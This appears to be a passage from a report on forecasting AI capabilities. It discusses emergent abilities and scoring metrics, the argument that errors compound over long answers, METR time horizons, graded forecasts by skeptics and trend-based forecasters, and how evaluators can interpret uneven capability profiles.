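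The point about users is right about what a benchmark should report, but how close the wrong answers are still matters to someone forecasting when users will get the correct answer, 38. The doubt about prediction is more serious, because a gradual score can mislead too. The small models in the University of Chicago experiment got about 80 percent of digits right. If their mistakes had been independent, about 17 percent of their eight-digit products would have been entirely right. Under 1 percent were, because the mistakes were concentrated in the middle digits. A forecaster who saw 80 percent and expected success with a little more training would have been wrong.

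Schaeffer and colleagues accept that independence is only an approximation, and say that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under a gradual score

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for real jumps by training small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, in reversed format with index hints, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly.

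Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had caused the split by replacing it with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. This measure has no threshold, but it is strict because one badly predicted digit determines it. The runs still fell into two groups.

As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful training runs mostly rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent at four model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump from failure to success, and the size at which it appears will depend on chance. Large models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so outsiders usually see the result of only one training run.

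The models also showed a real threshold in the number of layers. One-layer models were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never extended addition to longer numbers, however wide they were.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when an ability appears in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training ten seeds of each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very small for much of training, then rose abruptly between two saved versions.

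At the same point, some attention heads learned to attend to the previous token, and others learned to find what had followed it earlier. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier version, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. This suggests it could already do the rest of the task and mainly lacked these attention patterns. Similarly, models often fail at long addition because they attend to the wrong digits. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and in more runs, so a forecaster could predict roughly which model sizes would succeed, but not when a given run would.

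*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling a jump real, including using a continuous score, separating problems by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump. Those internal changes could provide a warning, but only to people who can inspect the model during training.

### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

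The same formula supports a well-known skeptical forecast. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was also at Meta at the time, presented it in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. That probability goes to zero as answers get longer, and LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

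Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct but rests on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

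The first assumption fails for ordinary text. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the risk of error lies in the 5 to 10 percent of tokens that depend on distant context. In a 1,000-token answer where every token has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of no error is 0.004 percent. If only 50 tokens carry that risk, the chance is 61 percent. They based this model on other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. The model also helps little with long arithmetic, where almost every digit can go wrong.

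Independence also fails in arithmetic. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model should not need the earlier digits of the answer to get the last one right. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two models often got the last digit wrong when they wrote the whole answer, and got it right more often when given the correct earlier digits.

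The assumption that matters most is that later tokens never undo an earlier error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent formal version of the argument, also makes this assumption. Suppose instead that a model with 99 percent accuracy per digit checks its work after every ten digits and rewrites any block that contains a mistake. About 90 percent of blocks are right the first time, so the model writes about 1,100 digits to produce a correct 1,000-digit answer. If it checked only at the end and started again after each failure, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average.

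This assumes that the check never misses a mistake. If it misses one bad block in 20, the model gets 59 percent of 1,000-digit answers right, compared with 0.004 percent without checking. Errors still compound, but much more slowly. They stop compounding only if the model can later repair what the first check missed. If the model tends to make the same mistake twice, checking by repetition will help less than calculated here.

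If a model checks its work, a wrong digit doesn't make the final answer wrong when the model finds and corrects it 50 tokens later. The outcome at one token then depends on what happens at others, so the chance of success is not a product of separate chances. LeCun's formula therefore describes only a model that writes straight through without reviewing its work. Miranda proposes comparing the descriptions with independent and dependent token outcomes on models paired with a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, but has not yet published results.

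The multiplication record is also hard to reconcile with a high, fixed error rate. If a model writes 5,000 tokens to multiply two 20-digit numbers, never repairs a mistake and succeeds 98 percent of the time, it can make only about four fatal mistakes per million tokens. Either the error rate has become extremely low or the models repair some of their mistakes. In his slide, LeCun ruled out this kind of progress without a major redesign.

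### Small gains per step and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from LeCun's assumptions and drew a hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p.

When accuracy per step, p, is already high, a small gain in p greatly increases H, the length of task the model can complete. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to have nearly stopped at 99 percent, just as H was growing fastest. METR's time horizons could therefore keep doubling while p improved by less and less.

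Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written working, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record in fewer than half of its trials by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half. The first turn is unusually easy because it adds a number to zero, but the models also did much better when Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately.

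Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they made more new errors as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors. Larger models still showed the effect.

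Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern, or because their earlier working was no longer in the record.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* describes such an effect with a formula: the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the failure rate when all earlier steps are right and c measures how much earlier errors affect it. With q at 0.1 percent and c at 0.02, the average failure rate reaches 0.7 percent by step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not estimate q or c from data.

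Self-conditioning cannot lower an exact-match score if a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters when the model can still recover, because it makes recovery less likely. It also means that LeCun's assumption that later errors are independent of earlier ones was too optimistic for models that answer directly.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, this time with written working. The error rates below follow from the formula for H:

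| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The best and worst of these differ by less than 0.2 points in accuracy per step but by a factor of 18 in length. A list of numbers can be added in any order, so the task is easier to divide up than one where each step depends on the previous result. Sinha and colleagues say that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

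### Reading the shape of a decline

The formula can also help diagnose a failure. An evaluator estimates p from the scores at one length, uses it to predict the score at a longer length, and compares the prediction with the result. A slow decline that matches the prediction is consistent with independent errors. Independent errors don't explain a drop from perfect to near zero after one extra digit, because that digit adds only one more chance for an error. Such a drop suggests that the model can't represent some part of the longer problem, such as a position it never saw in training.

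Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. If each of n steps independently had probability p of being correct, accuracy would be pⁿ. This fitted the results poorly, because accuracy tended to stay close to 100 percent and then fall faster than pⁿ. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors in attention add up over the length of the input and cause a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold.

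Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can push the output. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r n²)).

It matched most of their results well, though it failed completely on one task until they changed the problem. The table compares the three patterns for models that all start to fail badly around 50 digits:

| Digits | Independent slips | Accumulating errors (q = 2) | Missing representation |
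|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 51 | 49% | 49% | 0% |
| 100 | 25% | 16% | 0% |

Jelassi and colleagues' models with absolute position encoding, which collapsed at six digits, clearly fit the last column. One of their models with relative encoding is less clear-cut. It scored 97.2 percent at 15 digits and 21.3 percent at 20. Independent slips would give about 96 percent at 20 digits, and accumulating errors with q = 2 would give about 87 percent, so something else must have gone wrong. But the measured scores are averages over three runs, and one run may have held up much better than the others.

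Averaging across runs can also make a sudden collapse look gradual. If five runs fail completely beyond 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 digits respectively, their average score falls in even steps of 20 points. An evaluator therefore has to look at each run separately.

The horizontal axis can mislead in the opposite direction. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) notes that a Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the chances to make a mistake. With a constant error rate of 1 percent per move, success falls from 73 percent at five disks to 28 percent at seven and 8 percent at eight. This looks like a collapse when plotted against disks but a slow decline when plotted against moves. The collapse that Apple's researchers saw at seven or eight disks is therefore weak evidence of a missing rule, and the positions of the first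 mistakes are better evidence.

### What a forecaster can extrapolate

If accuracy declines slowly as problems get longer, in a way that fits independent slips, a forecaster can make two predictions. The error rate per step predicts how the same model will do on longer problems. If that rate has also been falling steadily from one model to the next, its trend predicts when later models will succeed. In the earlier table, the second and third models got 92 and 96 percent of digits right. From those two figures alone, a forecaster could have predicted that the sixth model would get 61 percent of 100-digit answers exactly right, while the exact-match score was still below 2 percent. This is the best case for a trend-based forecast, since the jump in exact-match score can be predicted well in advance.

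When errors accumulate toward a threshold, high scores on short problems give little indication of the length at which accuracy will start to fall. The evaluator needs to fit a curve to results from lengths where the model has already started to fail. If accuracy levels off instead, the model is probably correcting its mistakes, and the forecast should hold for longer problems as long as the model has enough tokens to keep checking its work.

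After a sudden collapse, forecasters cannot use scores below the limit to predict scores above it, and they have no falling error rate to extend. The next model may have the same limit or none. For example, a new training method let the University of Chicago's small network multiply. Forecasters therefore need to find out what the model is missing, whether developers know how to supply it, and whether they have a reason to. Skeptics are right that more training of the same kind may not help, but the collapse is not evidence that a fix will be hard to find.

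## How skeptical and trend-based forecasts have fared

Skeptics and trend-based forecasters both say that events have proved them right. Several of their predictions have reached their deadlines and can now be checked, although the record covers only a few years.

### Keeping score

A forecast needs a date and a measure that others can check, and the measure must not change before then. Vague claims should get no credit even if they come true. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold, includes Marcus's prediction that pure language models will still make stupid errors in 2029. Somebody will find a stupid error in almost any system, and if a system made none, a defender of the prediction could say that it was no longer a pure language model.

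The Brier score is the usual measure for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. No model solved one that year, so McLau's forecast has a squared error of 0.36, while a skeptic's forecast of 1 percent would have an error of almost zero. But AI solved one in September 2026, so McLau was about nine months too early, while someone who expected it in 2054 was 28 years too late. When a forecast is about timing, how far off it was matters as well as whether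 the event happened by the deadline.

### Todd and the forecasting panel

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) and members of the public. Todd expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, to be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The actual best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

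| Question | Most other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | range included the result | 5.7% |

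Todd counts two clear misses, both much too low, and three forecasts inside the stated range. Two of those three are for the end of 2026, so they aren't settled yet. One is the time horizon, and the other is the leading AI companies' annualized revenue, for which Todd thinks the median forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

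Todd says the numbers were low because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and simply extending the new trend would have been more accurate.

A forecast of a further jump would have been wrong, at least in the short run. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

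### A forecast that looked too low after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up, and gave a 60 percent chance that the horizon would fall between 15 and 40 hours.

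By 5 March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if it could be measured.

The 12-hour figure is weak evidence by itself, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the new model would hardly have improved on the old one, and at the high end it would already have reached nearly three times the December forecast. Results on individual tasks are more convincing. The test had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

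The January forecast may still prove closer than the revised one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models of November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, it is at the upper end of Cotra's original range and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since January.

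### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measured quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

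| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Grouping the predictions by type gives an overall grade between 58 and 66 percent, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The published graph of time horizons contained an error. Real horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the model behind it. A fair scorer should use the published curve, since readers could not have known about the other forecast.

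Nine months after that first grading, the same group decided that its forecast had been too slow in one important respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI itself. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4 percent even under their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

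That is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and if the figure were 1.3, there would be little to explain. The episode counts against the group's earlier model, but it is too early in 2026 to credit a forecast about 2027.

### METR's update of November 2026

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, so its accuracy matters to both sides. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

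1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

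where t is the human time, H is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With H at two hours and b at 1, the agent should succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. This doesn't mean that every two-hour task is a coin flip. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

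On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of measurements, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. Greenblatt supplies the earlier figures in this table:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
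| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Over two years, the slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by 11 and the fastest by about 100. Forecasters who trusted the long-run trend were right that horizons would keep growing exponentially, but their forecasts were far too low.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the author treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change all horizons, old and new, by the same factor of 2.3, so it wouldn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate could be biased if METR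 gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress through the short tasks look more impressive than it was. But this effect can't explain the recent pace of progress, since the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

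Long time horizons are the hardest to measure and interpret. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged test by February, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear, because every task in the test can be done alone, while most human projects that last months need collaboration. In a January note, METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. The test's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and Naam finds far shorter horizons on work inside AI companies.

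The November tests also included work that requires judgment, and models did worse there. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This supports the skeptics and the task-by-task view more than the trend-based view, although the designs were better than a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Until someone establishes one, forecasters can't use trend extrapolation to predict when models will acquire good judgment.

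### Skeptics' dated predictions

Marcus has made more public bets than most skeptics, and the ones whose deadlines have passed mostly favor him. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not accept. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's forecast "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

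| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no AI smarter than any one human | end of 2025 | held |
| Marcus: no single system does more than four of ten listed tasks | end of 2025 | probably held |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one of several milestones | end of 2025 | failed, on a plain reading |
| Marcus: AI does fewer than eight of the same ten tasks | end of 2027 | open |
| Wadhwa and Marcus: no artificial general intelligence | 2029 | open |

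The ten tasks come from Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Marcus sets out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* A task counts as done if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks. He gave Marcus odds of ten to one, which makes sense only for someone at least 91 percent sure of winning.

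Brundage probably offered too much. If AI has an independent 80 percent chance of doing each task, it will do eight or more only 68 percent of the time, and if the chance is 70 percent, only 38 percent of the time. So Marcus could win even if AI does most of what he listed. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. They also gave a 99 percent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 percent chance that it would turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. If Marcus wins, it will show that AI was not good at everything by 2027, which is a much weaker claim than that it can't reason.

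The same is true of the oldest of these bets. In June 2022, after Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. They may well win, depending on how judges define general intelligence.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who bet on slower progress in general, did worse. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one item on a list happened by the end of 2025. The list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, high scores on a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark, a robot that handles dishes about as fast as a person, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025 and had nearly solved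 the mathematics benchmark by then. The robot and Tesla items were much safer for them.

Marcus's clearest miss was also in mathematics. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict how far AI would soon get in the subject. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

According to an author's note under one of his posts, Marcus has made predictions about neural networks since 2001 and "nearly all of them have held true." Nobody can score that claim without a list of dates and measures. His October 2023 essay on multiplication also gave no date, so it can't be scored as a forecast. But the weakness it described was still common in May 2025, so anyone who had used the essay to predict the next 18 months would have done quite well.

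Another of Marcus's predictions for 2029, that human experts will still far outperform AI in many jobs, also looks likely to prove correct as of the end of 2026. Traders on Manifold gave it a 76 percent chance, and results from METR's judgment tasks support it.

### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. Todd estimated a 7 percent chance that this would happen by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86, worse than McLau's 0.36.

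AI solved one of them less than two years after the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity in a finite time. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it.

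In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by then.

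When the researchers answered the survey, the best public model struggled to multiply ten-digit numbers. A skeptic who took this as a sign of weak reasoning would have found 2054 reasonable, perhaps even early. Models got better at arithmetic over the same two years, but no one could have predicted from the number of digits a model could multiply that it would soon settle famous conjectures.

One wrong step can ruin a long proof, just as it can ruin a long multiplication. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the forecast that language models would stay limited in mathematical reasoning. They are weaker evidence that a single model has a low error rate per step, because thousands of agents working together can discard many failed attempts. Skeptics can also reasonably reply that Marcus had said some kind of hybrid might work, and that a language model that searches with the help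 of a proof checker could count as one. That would defend his view of how models have to be built, but not a prediction about what they would fail to do.

The originality of the Navier–Stokes proof is also in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for the idea, but not whether the theorem is true.

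Trend-based forecasters can claim to have predicted that aggregate progress would continue, but they did not foresee what it would lead to. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and new insights. The task-by-task view explains the result more easily, since a computer can check a formal proof. But its supporters should have expected mathematics to advance early, and few of them gave a date.

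Even a narrow prediction in this field can be hard to score. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When Cotra graded the prediction on Planned Obsolescence, the outcome was more ambiguous than it had seemed by the middle of the year, when AI had proved dozens of theorems and the prediction looked clearly wrong.

### A short record from unusual years

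Most of these forecasts cover a period of 18 months to four years, and the most ambitious bets on both sides are still open. They also overlap a great deal. Better models raise scores on FrontierMath, programming benchmarks and METR's tasks all at once, so someone who is too low on one will probably be too low on the rest. If any two of ten forecast errors have a correlation of 0.7, the ten together are worth only about 1.4 independent ones:

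10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7) ≈ 1.4.

The selection of forecasts makes both sides look better. Todd, Cotra and the *AI 2027* group graded their own forecasts, and people who do that are probably more careful forecasters than most. Marcus chose opponents such as Musk, whose claims were so extreme that a moderate trend-based forecaster would also have bet against them. The record therefore contains few cases in which a skeptic and a trend-based forecaster gave different probabilities for the same event.

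Trend-based forecasts were more accurate than skeptical ones when the two differed on something a computer could score, though even the trend-based forecasts were usually too low. Skeptics did best when they predicted that AI would not soon be good at everything. This record supports extending trends for tasks like those on the benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about judgment, because there is hardly any record of judgment to score.

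Spending on AI also grew very fast in these years, which helped forecasters who extended trends. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, so they forecast later dates than they otherwise would, before accounting for any speedup from AI doing the research. No one has yet been able to score trend-based forecasts of language models during a long fall in investment.

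## How evaluators should read an uneven capability profile

If AI stays bad at some things while becoming very good at others, evaluators will have to decide what its low scores mean.

### What makes a profile jagged

A capability profile is a system's scores on a stated set of tasks. Tasks A and B form an inversion when people do at least as well on B as on A, but the system does clearly worse on B. A profile is jagged if it contains inversions, and the share of task pairs that are inversions measures how jagged it is.

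An uneven profile contains an inversion only if the model scores higher on a test that people find harder. A model that gets 90 percent on a school algebra test and 40 percent on an Olympiad paper has an uneven profile but no inversion, because people find the Olympiad harder too. If the scores were reversed, the two tests would form an inversion. The evaluator also has to say which people the model is being compared with, because accountants and ten-year-olds would produce different inversions.

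Bhatia's 15-puzzle model shows how training can produce an inversion. Bhatia trained it on puzzles written as strings of tokens: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a period once the puzzle was solved. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new scrambled boards, in all but two cases with exactly the moves its training-data generator would have made. It failed, however, on a board one move from completion. Given a board that was already solved, it should have written the period immediately, but it made a few moves and then tried an impossible one.

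Hardly any of the training boards started near the solution. When Bhatia plotted accuracy against the number of moves needed, it was almost perfect for move counts that were common in training but plummeted on easier boards. The overall score of 99.9 percent doesn't reflect this drop, because random test boards are hardly ever easy either.

Every solution passes through a board one move from completion, so the model made that final move correctly in all 2,998 puzzles it solved. It failed only when a puzzle started from such a board. An evaluator could test the model by showing it the earlier moves of a longer solution before the nearly solved board. If the model then finished the puzzle, the form of the question had been the obstacle, although the model might be relying on the earlier moves rather than on the positions of the tiles.

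### Four causes of a low score

A low score can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different test:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | many attempts, in several layouts, with every reasonable kind of help | no more successes than guessing would give |
| The ability is unreliable | many attempts at the same items | the same item comes out right on some attempts and wrong on others |
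| The format blocks it | the same problems in a different layout | a large jump in accuracy |
| The evaluator did not elicit it | better prompts, room for written steps, a larger budget | a large jump with the problems unchanged |

Absence of the capability is the hardest cause to establish, because the evaluator has to rule out the other three first. It also takes many attempts. A model with a 26 percent success rate would still fail ten attempts in a row about one time in 20. For 100 failures in a row, the success rate that gives the same odds is 3 percent, and for 1,000 it is 0.3 percent. A developer who needs one usable answer from a thousand attempts, and can recognize it, may care about a success rate that would show up as zero in an ordinary test.

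An evaluator who repeats a whole test can detect unreliability only by comparing results item by item. A score of 50 percent can mean that the model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, or that it solves each item half the time. Checking answers and voting across repeated attempts help much more in the second case.

Further training can also bring out an ability the model already has, but it may teach the ability as well. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, warn that a model with a low score before such training may still know the mathematics, since the score also depends on the prompt and on how the tester extracts the answer. Evaluators can help distinguish existing ability from new learning by training the model on easy problems in the test's format. These problems teach it how to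 answer but not how to solve the hard problems, so a large gain on the hard problems suggests that the model already had the ability.

### How much one score tells you about another

Knowing why a model failed one test doesn't tell an evaluator how it will do on the next. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts two extreme answers. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, and a score on one says nothing about the others. In the other, a single general factor g accounts for everything that the benchmarks share:

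score on an item = λ × g + error,

where λ, the loading, is how strongly the item depends on g.

Recent studies come much closer to the single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) did the same with fewer tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on many more models.

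| Study | Benchmarks | Models | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Capability or Many?* | 12 | a snapshot of leading models | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 | 156 | 75% |

For comparison, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* puts the usual figure for human test-takers at 40 to 60 percent.

Predicting one benchmark score from another is harder than these percentages suggest. In the first study, the 12 benchmarks have a total variance of 12 units, and the first component accounts for 9.53 of them. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would be 1 + 11r, so r would be about 0.78. Knowing a model's score on one benchmark would then multiply the typical error in predicting its score on another by √(1 − 0.78²), or about 0.63. This 37 percent reduction is useful,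 but the actual score could still differ substantially from the prediction.

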